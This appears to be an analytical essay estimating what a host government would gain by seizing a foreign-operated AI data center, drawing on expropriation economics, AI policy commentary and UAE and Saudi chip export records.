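# What a Host State Would Gain by Seizing a Foreign-Operated AI Data Center

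## What a foreign-operated AI data center contains, and how to measure a gain from seizing it

An AI data center is a group of buildings housing computers that make AI models and run them for users. Companies, many of them American, now put these sites abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States, some running and some only planned, and found that US companies operate 18% of them. The share is 48% when weighted by investment, and 56% among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because they come from news reports and announcements up to the third quarter of 2024.

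Suppose the government of one of these countries takes a site by force or by decree. That government is the host state, and the foreign company that runs the computers is the operator, regardless of who owns the land, the building or the chips. The host state's gain is harder to work out than the operator's loss, because the parts of the site behave differently once the operator has left. Chips keep working until they break, copied files don't break but become outdated, and engineers can go home.

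### What stands on the site

Most of the cost of building an AI data center goes to accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites estimates that computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the cost of a site. The rest goes to land, concrete, wiring and cooling.

Operators pack accelerators close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard cabinet, or rack, from the chipmaker Nvidia. It is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of Nvidia's accelerators (graphics processing units, or GPUs) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat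 to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outside the building.

Besides accelerators, the data center contains ordinary processors, storage drives and the network switches that connect thousands of servers. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators for outages. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to what the computers consume, so a site with a 100-megawatt supply can provide roughly 67 to 83 megawatts to its computers. That is enough for several hundred racks and tens of thousands of GPUs.

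All of this has to work at once. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the loss of cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. It also reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, causing structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. A host state that storms a data center could damage it in much the same way.

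The data center also contains software, from the drivers that let a chip accept instructions to the programs that divide one job among thousands of chips. It may hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model. It also stores customers' data, including the documents they upload, the questions they send and the databases they rent space for. Technicians on site replace failed parts, while engineers who may be in another country manage the machines over the network.

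### Training and inference

The files a site holds depend on the work it does. Training creates a model. Thousands of accelerators process a huge body of text, images or other data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's weights a little at each step. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights.

A training site therefore holds the training data, the code for the run and successive saved versions of the weights, perhaps for an unreleased model. A site that only serves users holds their requests and at most a copy of finished weights. Some sites hold no weights worth taking, because their customers run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Brookings groups the inference that a developer runs for its own research with training, among the more sensitive uses. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers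 in a finished site.

Companies also choose different locations for training and inference. According to Brookings, inference benefits from being near the user because a distant server responds more slowly, while training depends much less on location. Epoch AI doubts that distance matters much even for inference. A current model takes about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply, while a signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo. Driverless cars and some video games may be exceptions. The argument is strong for chatbots, so an operator that loses a serving site could serve the same customers from another country if it has spare machines there, leaving the host state with the computers but without the business that made them profitable.

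Most accelerators can do either job, so an operator can change what a site holds by changing the work it sends there. An operator that expects a seizure can remove its best weights beforehand.

### Who owns which part

A foreign-operated AI data center usually has more than one owner. According to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's note for investors, large financings often divide the key rights among a landowner, a development company, a project company, an operating company, a separate company that holds the equipment, the owner of the intellectual property, and the lenders' own vehicles. The developer of the AI model may be only a tenant.

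The host state, or a company close to it, can be one of these owners. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that the Emirati AI company G42 leads the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, with backing from OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. Just Security, a law and policy journal, raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster under the Gulf deals and US companies would rent their portion. If the local owner answers to the government, a seizure would give the state the use of the rented portion and any files the tenants failed to remove, but no new ownership of the chips.

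The opposite case, a domestic site under foreign control, is common. In the data of Richardson and colleagues, domestic companies operated only 10% of the projects, with 11% of the investment, though the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of all projects. Several governments may claim legal authority over one site. The host state can do so because the site is on its territory, and the operator's home government can do so because the company is its national. Richardson and colleagues stress that neither claim amounts to control. Control depends on whether a government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

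### What counts as a seizure

Seizure here means that the host state takes physical control of the site without the operator's consent, whether by sending soldiers or by issuing a decree that the operator's staff obey by handing over the site.

UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide to international investment law from the UN's trade and development body, defines direct expropriation as a compulsory transfer of title or an outright physical seizure. Indirect expropriation leaves the owner with title but permanently destroys the investment's value, or deprives the owner of any meaningful ability to manage, use or control it. States typically owe no compensation for ordinary regulation in the public interest, even when it hurts an owner just as badly.

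These legal categories do not quite match physical seizure. A decree that transfers the building's title to a ministry while the operator keeps running the computers is a direct expropriation but not a seizure. A state that already owns every rack and expels the tenant seizes the site, even though no title changes hands.

Host states have many tools milder than seizure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list taxing the operator, inspecting the site, and requiring local partners and in-country data storage. Quinn Emanuel adds harsher ones, such as refusing to renew permits, limiting grid power, or pressing the operator to sell to a domestic buyer. Such pressure works better once the machines are in place, since a campus that depends on one grid connection cannot move.

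A government weighing a seizure could instead use these tools, which bring in money, and sometimes computing power, while the operator keeps repairing the hardware and updating the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that any version of an AI system on a local site will fall behind without continued access to its provider. A host state's baseline is the AI capability it would have had without a seizure, through purchase, rental or open-weight models. A captured asset is valuable only to the extent that it improves on that baseline.

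### Three tests

*Can the host state use the asset without the operator?* A GPU needs power, cooling and software that still starts. Weights need enough accelerators to run on, and a key if the operator has encrypted them. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that computing has no single geographic point of capture and relies on chips, software, energy and data centers together. A state that seizes a data center gets one or two of these and must find the others. The popular comparison between computing and oil is misleading because a state that seizes an oil field already has the oil.

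*How long does the asset stay ahead of the baseline?* This period is its useful life. It can end because the asset declines, as when chips fail and nobody can replace them, or because the baseline improves, as when a model better than the stolen one becomes free to download.

*Can the operator cancel or recover it?* The operator might revoke a licence, withhold an update or disable a machine remotely, and its home government might negotiate the return of the site. The effect of these measures depends heavily on whether the asset can be copied. Weights and customer data are files, so once the state has readable copies, it can store them anywhere. Even after a settlement, no one could prove that it had deleted them all. The operator still has the originals, though, and keeps improving them.

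Accelerators are physical objects, so the operator loses any that the state seizes, and a settlement can return them. Some are easier to carry off than others. Brookings notes that standalone GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a single processor about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

### The gain as a sum

These tests fit into one formula. For any asset, the host state's gain over T months is

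G = Σₜ (sₜ × Vₜ − Bₜ) − L

where the sum runs over the months t = 1 to T, and

- sₜ is the share of the asset still usable in month t, between 0 and 1;
- Vₜ is what the whole asset, in working order, would be worth to the host state in that month after running costs;
- Bₜ is the baseline, the value that the state would have had in that month from the same money and effort without a seizure;
- L is the supply and trade that the state loses in retaliation.

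Each month's gain is what the captured asset yields minus what the state would have had anyway. The total gain is the sum of these monthly gains minus the losses from everyone else's reaction. If the asset's useful life ends before T, the sum stops there, because a sensible government would then give up the asset and go back to buying or renting. If retaliation prevents that, the shortfall belongs in L.

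L is the hardest term to estimate and could easily be the largest. It covers the loss of chip deliveries, foreign cloud services, investment and the operator's taxes. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, which put the country in the same favored category as longstanding NATO allies, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. A host state with that status has a lot to lose, because Washington could revoke it.

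L also includes compensation. A state can lawfully expropriate property only for a public purpose, without discrimination, under due process and with payment. A foreign investor whose home country has an investment treaty with the host state can often sue before an international tribunal, which usually awards money and rarely orders the asset returned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which has an interest in selling such claims, cites a study by the World Bank's arbitration center that found states had paid or settled about 90% of damages awards with known outcomes. The firm also describes a German investor, Franz Sedelmayer, who pursued Russia's assets for a decade and recovered only part of his award.

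A hypothetical site shows how the terms interact. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia Blackwell chips earns its operator nearly $200 million a month, assuming that each GB200 unit rents for $10 an hour and customers use 70% of capacity. A host state would not inherit those customers, so let V be $100 million a month. Let the baseline be $40 million a month and the total loss from retaliation $500 million. Suppose 80% of the site works in the first year, 60% in the second and 30% in the third.

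In the first year the state is ahead by 80 − 40 = $40 million a month, or $480 million in all. In the second it is ahead by $20 million a month, or $240 million. In the third the site yields $30 million a month against a baseline of $40 million, so its useful life ended at month 24. The sum is $720 million, and after retaliation the gain is $220 million. Small changes in the assumptions can wipe it out:

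| Case | Sum over months ($ million) | Retaliation ($ million) | Gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 720 | 500 | 220 |
| Site stands dark for the first three months | 480 | 500 | −20 |
| Baseline is 60 a month instead of 40 | 240 | 500 | −260 |
| Operator disables every chip on day one | 0 | 500 | −500 |

The second row assumes that restarting the site uses up the money and engineers that would otherwise have supplied the baseline. Three months may be generous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large cloud company needs roughly a year to bring a new 100-megawatt site to full capacity, even with its own staff and suppliers.

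Market prices are also only a stand-in for V. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI in a war may value a month of computing that nobody can switch off at far more than its rental price, and a high enough V makes even the third row positive. That argument holds only if the first and third tests come out well, because chips that the operator can disable from abroad don't provide this security. The gains from separate assets also can't simply be added together. Captured weights that run only on the captured chips use the same months of computing, so counting both in full would count those months twice.

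## What economic theory and AI analysts predict

Economists studied seizures of foreign-owned property, mostly mines, oil fields and factories, long before AI data centers existed. They tried to explain why a government might seize a site and why it usually doesn't. AI analysts have written much less about seizures, often a sentence or two inside a longer argument, and they disagree about how much a captured data center would matter.

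### How power shifts once the company has invested

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government gains bargaining power over a foreign company once the company has invested. A mining company that hasn't yet invested can walk away, so a government that wants the mine offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the shafts and built the railway, it can't take them home, and the government can raise taxes, demand part of the ownership or take the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date after the company has spent its money. He expected the effect to be weaker in industries with fast-changing technology, where the host still wants the company's next product.

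Part of this applies to data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a company with capital sunk in a country is easier to negotiate with than one serving it from another continent, but they note that the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. The host therefore has little leverage over the operator while the campus is half-built, and should gain much more in the months when the racks come in. That leverage should weaken again as the chips age and the host starts to want the next generation. Vernon's cycle, which a mine goes through once, could therefore repeat with every delivery of chips to a data center.

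### The know-how that leaves with the owner

In *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1984), Eaton and Gersovitz worked out when a government gains from seizing a foreign-run plant. The country in their model produces one good from capital, labour and management, defined as technical knowledge, organisational skill and access to foreign markets. If the government seizes a plant, it keeps the capital, but the foreign managers leave and no other foreigners replace them.

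Call the output F(K, H, L). Without a seizure, the country has to pay for the capital and managers that came from abroad. Competition among investors leaves it everything else:

income without seizure = F(K, H, L) − r(K − K₀) − s(H − H₀)

K₀ and H₀ are the capital and managers the country already had, r is what each unit of foreign capital costs, including repayment of the principal, and s is a manager's pay. After a seizure the country pays none of these bills, but it has only its own managers and may suffer a penalty P:

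income after seizure = F(K, H₀, L) − P

A government that cares only about national income seizes if the second figure is larger than the first. Rearranged, the condition is

r(K − K₀) + s(H − H₀) − P > F(K, H, L) − F(K, H₀, L)

The left side is the money the government saves by not paying foreigners, minus the penalty. The right side is the output lost when the foreign managers leave. Seizure is attractive when the plant is expensive and easy to run, but not when it is useless without those managers.

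If investors can predict all of this, they stop investing just before seizure becomes worthwhile. Seizures then never happen, but the threat still makes the country poorer by keeping investment out. In reality, governments did seize plants. Eaton and Gersovitz cite an estimate that between 1956 and 1972 poorer countries seized, without compensation, about 20% of the value of the foreign investment they had received. A later version of their model explains this by assuming that investors learn how many local managers a country has only after they invest. If the country turns out to have more skilled people than they expected, its government may find that it can run the plants without them.

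Some of their other results are less obvious. When many investors compete, a harsher penalty can make the host country richer, because investors feel safer and bring more capital. With a single dominant investor, the result reverses and the investor gets the benefit. Training more local managers makes seizure more tempting, so foreign investment falls, and national income may fall too. Investors may also deliberately choose a worse technology if it would be less useful to a government that seized it. An AI operator would be making a similar choice if it kept its encryption keys in another country, which is somewhat less convenient.

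*Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp 2012) develops the point about know-how for countries where courts don't protect investors. In its model, a firm's technological lead over the government protects it as a property right would, because the government would run the business worse. The smaller the lead, the sooner the government takes over the industry. An AI campus combines several industries, and the operator's lead differs widely among them. By Opp's logic, the gas turbines and the power connection should be at greater risk than the servers, since most governments already know how to run a power plant.

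Opp also points out that a firm can delay part of the government's reward so that the government always has something to lose. The Gulf chip deals of May 2025 have a similar structure, whether or not anyone planned it. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the United States would let the United Arab Emirates buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American operators. If deliveries ran on schedule, a government that seized everything after two years would have about a million chips and would give up 500,000 newer ones each year after that.

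### Adding up the years

Eaton and Gersovitz's model covers a single period. A real government has to compare several years of running the site alone with several years of the contract. It should seize only if

ΣAₜ − P > ΣCₜ

where Aₜ is what the state can produce alone in year t, Cₜ is its share under the contract in that year, and P is the future supply it loses elsewhere in the economy. This is the earlier formula for the gain, with the contract as the baseline.

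Suppose the contract brings the host 30 units of currency a year in taxes and reserved capacity, and the government could produce output worth 60 in the first year after a seizure. If the asset is a mine with durable equipment, the government keeps producing 60 a year. Over ten years it receives 600 instead of 300, so it gains from seizure if the penalty is less than 300.

Now suppose the plant is a data center and the replacement chips come from the operator's country, which stops selling them. Assume, for illustration, that the value of the site's output falls by 40% a year as chips fail and go out of date. The state produces 60 in the first year, 36 in the second and about 22 in the third, for a total of 149 over ten years. Under the contract, the operator would have kept renewing the machines and the host would have received 30 a year, or 300 over the same period. The seizure leaves the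 state 151 worse off, even if no one punishes it.

| Case | Output alone | Share under contract | Gain before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, ten years | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Data center, ten years, another country sells replacements for 20 a year | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Data center, ten years, no replacements | 149 | 300 | −151 |
| Data center, no replacements, government looks two years ahead | 96 | 60 | 36 |

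The last row shows why fast-aging equipment doesn't rule out a seizure. A government that expects to lose power within two years, or to be at war, may not care about the other eight years. The penalty would still have to be below 36 for a seizure to be worthwhile, which is unlikely for a country with other data centers that depend on the same supplier.

### Does taking over a modern economy pay?

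Political scientists have debated the related question of whether conquering a modern economy pays. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers can extract a great deal from modern industrial societies. Germany took enormous resources from occupied Western Europe during the Second World War because most people kept working and the existing administration kept collecting taxes. Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that production has since spread across many countries, so a conqueror of one advanced economy would capture only a fragment of most supply chains. The conqueror would also lose foreign investment and struggle to force people to innovate.

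A host state has an easier task than Liberman's conquerors because it already governs the territory and doesn't have to pay for an occupation. It can order the electricity company to keep supplying the site and local technicians to keep working there. But Brooks' argument applies unusually well to the rest of a data center, because the chips come from a long foreign supply chain and many of the engineers who manage them may work in another country, where the host's police can't reach them.

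Neither book considers an asset like model weights. Brooks' knowledge workers carry their skills in their heads, and Eaton and Gersovitz's managers take their skills with them when they go home. Weights hold much of the value of a company's research in a file that may be on the captured drives. One of the main disagreements among AI analysts is how much this changes the old conclusions.

### Running the captured site

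In June 2024, almost a year before the Gulf deals, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner objected to building the largest AI clusters in the Middle East. He made the argument in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*. He objected partly because of the risk of dictatorships "physically seizing the datacenters" when the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, became intense. He thought they would use the sites to build and run AGI themselves. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

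Aschenbrenner mentions seizure in only part of a sentence and doesn't explain who would restart the machines or direct the training. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimates that the unpublished techniques of American AI companies would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger. If so, a state that captured the computers but not the techniques would miss much of the value, and only a training site is likely to hold many of those techniques.

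Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats seizure as a serious but low-ranked risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes about future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He warns that non-democratic governments that host large sites "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He says hosting lets a state run frontier AI at large scale but doesn't enable it to push the frontier.

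Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by abuses by democracies that are competitive in AI, then host states, and then AI companies. He adds in a footnote that foreign data centers pose little risk unless they are very large, and that they could help democracies compete with China. He still advises caution about placing very large ones in countries with weak legal protections.

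Amodei's distinction between running frontier AI and pushing the frontier may not last, though, if AI progresses as he expects. He writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, and that the current generation may be able to build the next one by itself in as little as one or two years. A state that seized a model like that would have a substitute for some of the engineers who left. In Eaton and Gersovitz's notation, H₀ would jump on the day of the seizure. But the model could help only after people had restarted the site, and only if the state could read the weights and keep enough chips running.

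Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more doubtful about how much a government gains from having a data center on its territory. In one of their examples, a data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and Kenya doesn't automatically control the models trained there. That example concerns ordinary hosting, whereas a seizure would be an attempt to take the control that hosting doesn't provide. They also warn that a local copy falls behind without updates, and a seizing state would have more trouble escaping that problem and its dependence on foreign suppliers for hardware.

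### Changing sides

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, calls embezzling imported GPUs "strategic suicide" in ordinary times, because a country that imports American chips depends on a great power for them. But if a conflict between the United States and China escalated and its outcome seemed to depend on AI, he thinks that "two million H100-equivalents at a critical time" might be substantial leverage. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and two million is about what Leicht thought the UAE could reach through 2026 if everything went well.

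Eaton and Gersovitz's model depends on the assumption that no other foreigners can replace the departing managers. Leicht's scenario drops this assumption, because China has engineers who can run large clusters and its own models to run on them. If the UAE gave China access to American-operated chips, the United States would lose the machines China gained, so the gap in computing power between the two countries would change by up to four million H100-equivalents.

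China would value these chips highly because it makes so few. Just Security reported projections of about 400,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, though it warned that the figure might be too low. At that rate, two million H100-equivalents would be five years of output, even if every Huawei chip matched an H100. A host that changed sides could offer China a great deal once, but its own supply would then shrink because China would struggle to provide replacements. The first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved only 3,000 chips.

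In the ten-year data center example, a state without replacements gains 30 in the first year and loses 181 over the other nine. A crisis that multiplies the value of computing in the first year multiplies both the captured output and the contract share the state gives up, so computing would have to be worth about six times as much as in an ordinary year for the state to break even. If the operator would have cut the host off during the crisis anyway, the contract is worth nothing that year, and a factor of three is enough. A seizure can therefore be rational in a less severe crisis if the state fears losing access than if it only wants more computing. Both figures leave out P, which would be large for a country that had just betrayed its main supplier.

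### Threatening without seizing

A government might also gain from the threat of a seizure, even if it never carries one out. Aschenbrenner worried that even an implicit threat would leave advanced AI at the mercy of a dictator, and recalled how America regretted its dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar comparison with OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could probably do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

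A host state can use this kind of leverage without engineers, model weights or encryption keys, because any government can cut the power to a data center. Leicht adds that AI output can't be stored like oil, so customers would feel a cut-off immediately. He estimates that a major oil power in the 2010s produced about 5% of the world's oil, and thinks the UAE might reach 5 to 10% of world AI computing at best.

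But repeating threats like this would hurt the host state. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, investors invest less when seizure is possible. Operators could also move work to other countries at the first sign of trouble. According to Just Security, Gulf states might freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips if they felt the United States had broken its word, or if AI became too important to leave to foreigners. The United States could respond by limiting or withdrawing export licences, or by threatening to. Since it lifted its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, it would have to reimpose controls there first.

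### Where the predictions can be tested

Amodei, Leicht and Aschenbrenner argue from incentives. They cite no expert survey or war game that tested a host-state seizure, so their rankings are informed guesses. But they disagree about matters of fact, and evidence could change those guesses.

Aschenbrenner expects a dictatorship to build AGI on captured machines, while Amodei thinks a host can only run what others have built. In 2025 Leicht noted that every ambitious attempt to catch up with the leading AI developers, except possibly Elon Musk's xAI, had failed despite heavy spending. This supports Amodei, since those companies had chips, money and willing staff. But they didn't have a frontier model's weights to start from, so their failure is weaker evidence about a state that captured some. A better test would be whether a team with a strong model and few experts can improve it.

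They also disagree about size. Amodei sees little danger below "very large" but gives no number, and Leicht's example is two million H100-equivalents spread over a whole country. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to grow from about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to ten million in 2028 and a hundred million in 2030. Leicht's two million would be twice the size of the largest cluster in 2026 but only a fiftieth of the largest in 2030. If Aschenbrenner is roughly right, the danger from any particular site depends heavily on the year in which the state seizes it.

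The most important disagreement is over whether a gain that lasts only months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner writes that "even months of lead on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Amodei warns that each generation of AI may help to build the next, making the leader hard to catch. If seizing a site could give a government such a lead, the site's later decline would hardly matter, and the ten-year sums above would be the wrong way to judge the seizure.

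Both arguments imply an advantage for whoever is already ahead, and a host state with a copy of someone else's model would at best start even with the leader. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing. Suppose a host state had 5%, the lower end of Leicht's best case for the UAE, and started with the same model as Google. If research speed rose in proportion to computing, the state would make as much progress in six months as Google makes in 1.2. If speed rose only with the square root of computing, it would make as much as Google makes in about 2.7 months. The state would fall behind either way, even if every captured chip worked from the first day. It could pull ahead only if the leader slowed down, for example to make its systems safer. Aschenbrenner expects China to skip safety precautions in such a race, and a host state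 might do the same.

A government that looked close to a decisive advantage would also be in danger. The data center can't move, its location is known, and the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 showed that such sites are easy to damage. A rival that agreed with Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to destroy the site before the government got it running.

A short-lived gain could still be decisive against weaker opponents, including a government's own citizens. Amodei describes an AI that reads a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. A state that ran such a system for two months would keep the list after the chips failed. It would also keep a weapon design or the details of a flaw found in a neighbour's computer systems. For uses like these, the captured model only has to do something that the state couldn't have done with an open-weight model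 on its own computers, even if it is no better than Google's.

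## What disclosures and export records show is on site

These scenarios all require a large cluster to seize, and by late 2026 much less had been built than the announcements suggest. Leicht's figure of two million H100-equivalents was his best case for the whole UAE through 2026. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of large data centers, projects about the same number for the country's flagship site alone, but not until early 2028. As of its November 23, 2026 update, the entry listed the site's current computing power as zero.

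### Who builds, owns and runs Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. A week later, G42 and its partners jointly announced their roles in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 would build the 1-gigawatt cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, then the newest version of its Blackwell chips. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the first fifth, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

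None of these announcements establishes who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 "likely" does and that OpenAI will use them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Reuters via The Straits Times, 2026). If Epoch AI is right, a seizure would amount to evicting OpenAI and Oracle. The state would gain sole use of the machines but lose the two tenants who know how to run them and probably pay for them.

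That could change soon. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors, according to Just Security. The same eviction would then also be a seizure of American property, which would strengthen the legal claim against the state and give Washington more reason to retaliate.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised that 200 megawatts would be running in 2026. That date hasn't changed, but no one has announced an opening. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start before the end of the year. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the 200 megawatts as expected.

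Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will be operational on December 1, 2026, with 253,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $7.6 billion. This is a guess from thin evidence. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution satellite image, from November 16, 2025, shows two partly constructed buildings. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both to finish at about the same time.

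### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

The May 2025 deal was a plan for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. G42's first large licence came six months later and was much smaller. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for "both companies", meaning G42 and Humain, the Saudi government's AI company. That limit applied to each company separately. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, cites an emailed statement from the department that used the word "each", and Varma, in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, gives the same reading. The two licences together therefore covered the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300s.

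Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data center. By that estimate, G42's licence covered enough chips for half of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, assuming G42 meant to put them all there. The licence covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had asked for. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch", and nobody has published its size.

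Microsoft is the clearest case of an American company with its own chips in the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, and had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an old chip with roughly a third of the raw speed of an H100. If Microsoft counted by raw speed, the two figures add up to about 27,000 H100-equivalents, around a tenth of what Epoch AI projects for the first two Stargate buildings. The licences permitted shipment and don't show how many of the additional chips had arrived. Microsoft brought in its chips for its own use, and a government that took them would be seizing something it didn't already control.

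The gap between plan and delivery is widest in Saudi Arabia. KFGO, an American news outlet, reported in November 2025 that Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and to develop data centers with Elon Musk's xAI, including one of 500 megawatts. It reported an estimated value of $1 billion for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By September 2026 Humain's plans had grown to more than 6 gigawatts, and it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for them, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية (Al-Eqtisadiah). At Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts. Just Security found that Humain had received at least some Blackwells in December 2025, and that some government services were reportedly using them.

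| Site or owner | Announced | Licensed | Known to have arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (G42, OpenAI, Oracle) | 1 GW, with 200 MW in 2026 | 35,000 Blackwells for G42; no licence needed since July 2026 | A first batch to G42, size unpublished |
| Microsoft in the UAE | More chips for its own cloud | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s (September 2025) | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
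| Humain in Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips, over 6 GW | 35,000 Blackwells | Some Blackwells in December 2025 |

Because the Saudi state already backs Humain, a seizure would matter mainly for any parts that xAI or another foreign partner came to run. Saudi Arabia also still needs American approval for its chips, so its baseline is lower than its neighbour's.

In France, by contrast, the Emirati investment company MGX has put money into a Paris data center campus whose main customer is Mistral, a French model developer already subject to French law. Washington also doesn't enforce its licence requirement for AI chips exported to France, so a French government that wanted more computing power could order it from Nvidia. The government would gain almost nothing by seizing the campus, and would face a lawsuit with Abu Dhabi.

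### What the UAE can now buy

In July 2026 the UAE moved much closer to France's position under US export rules. The US Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that affect which goods need an export licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), published on July 14 and effective from July 10, took the UAE out of two groups that face extra restrictions because of chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and put it into the favoured group A:5.

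Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered" access for the Emirati government and G42. The text is narrower than that. For most countries in A:5 the department doesn't enforce the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, but for the UAE it kept the requirement and exempted a list of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the government's contractors.
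- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone who will use the chips has to be on the list. MGX isn't, so it still needs licences, though the department says it will view its applications favourably. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. If the department does nothing, the exemption lapses, which gives Washington a simple way to put pressure on G42.

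The list matters for seizures because the licence requirement also applies to transfers inside the country, and government agencies are exempt from it. On a plain reading, chips that moved from Oracle to the Ministry of Defense would need no American licence, although other restrictions on particular uses and users would remain. If a state-owned corporation took the same chips, the transfer would be illegal, and companies that knowingly dealt with them afterwards could also be breaking American law under a separate prohibition that Morgan Lewis mentions. An Emirati government would therefore face fewer American legal obstacles if the ministry carried out the seizure. The department could respond by removing the ministry from the list, but only after the chips had been taken.

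Since July, a host government has been able to buy the chips it might otherwise have seized. Before then, a government that wanted 35,000 Blackwell chips beyond G42's quota had to ask Washington and might wait months. Seizing a site would still give the state the machines free and immediately. According to an estimate in Just Security, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center before the war with Iran. The gain from a seizure is therefore the price of an equivalent site plus a head start of about two years, or less if the state already has buildings waiting for chips.

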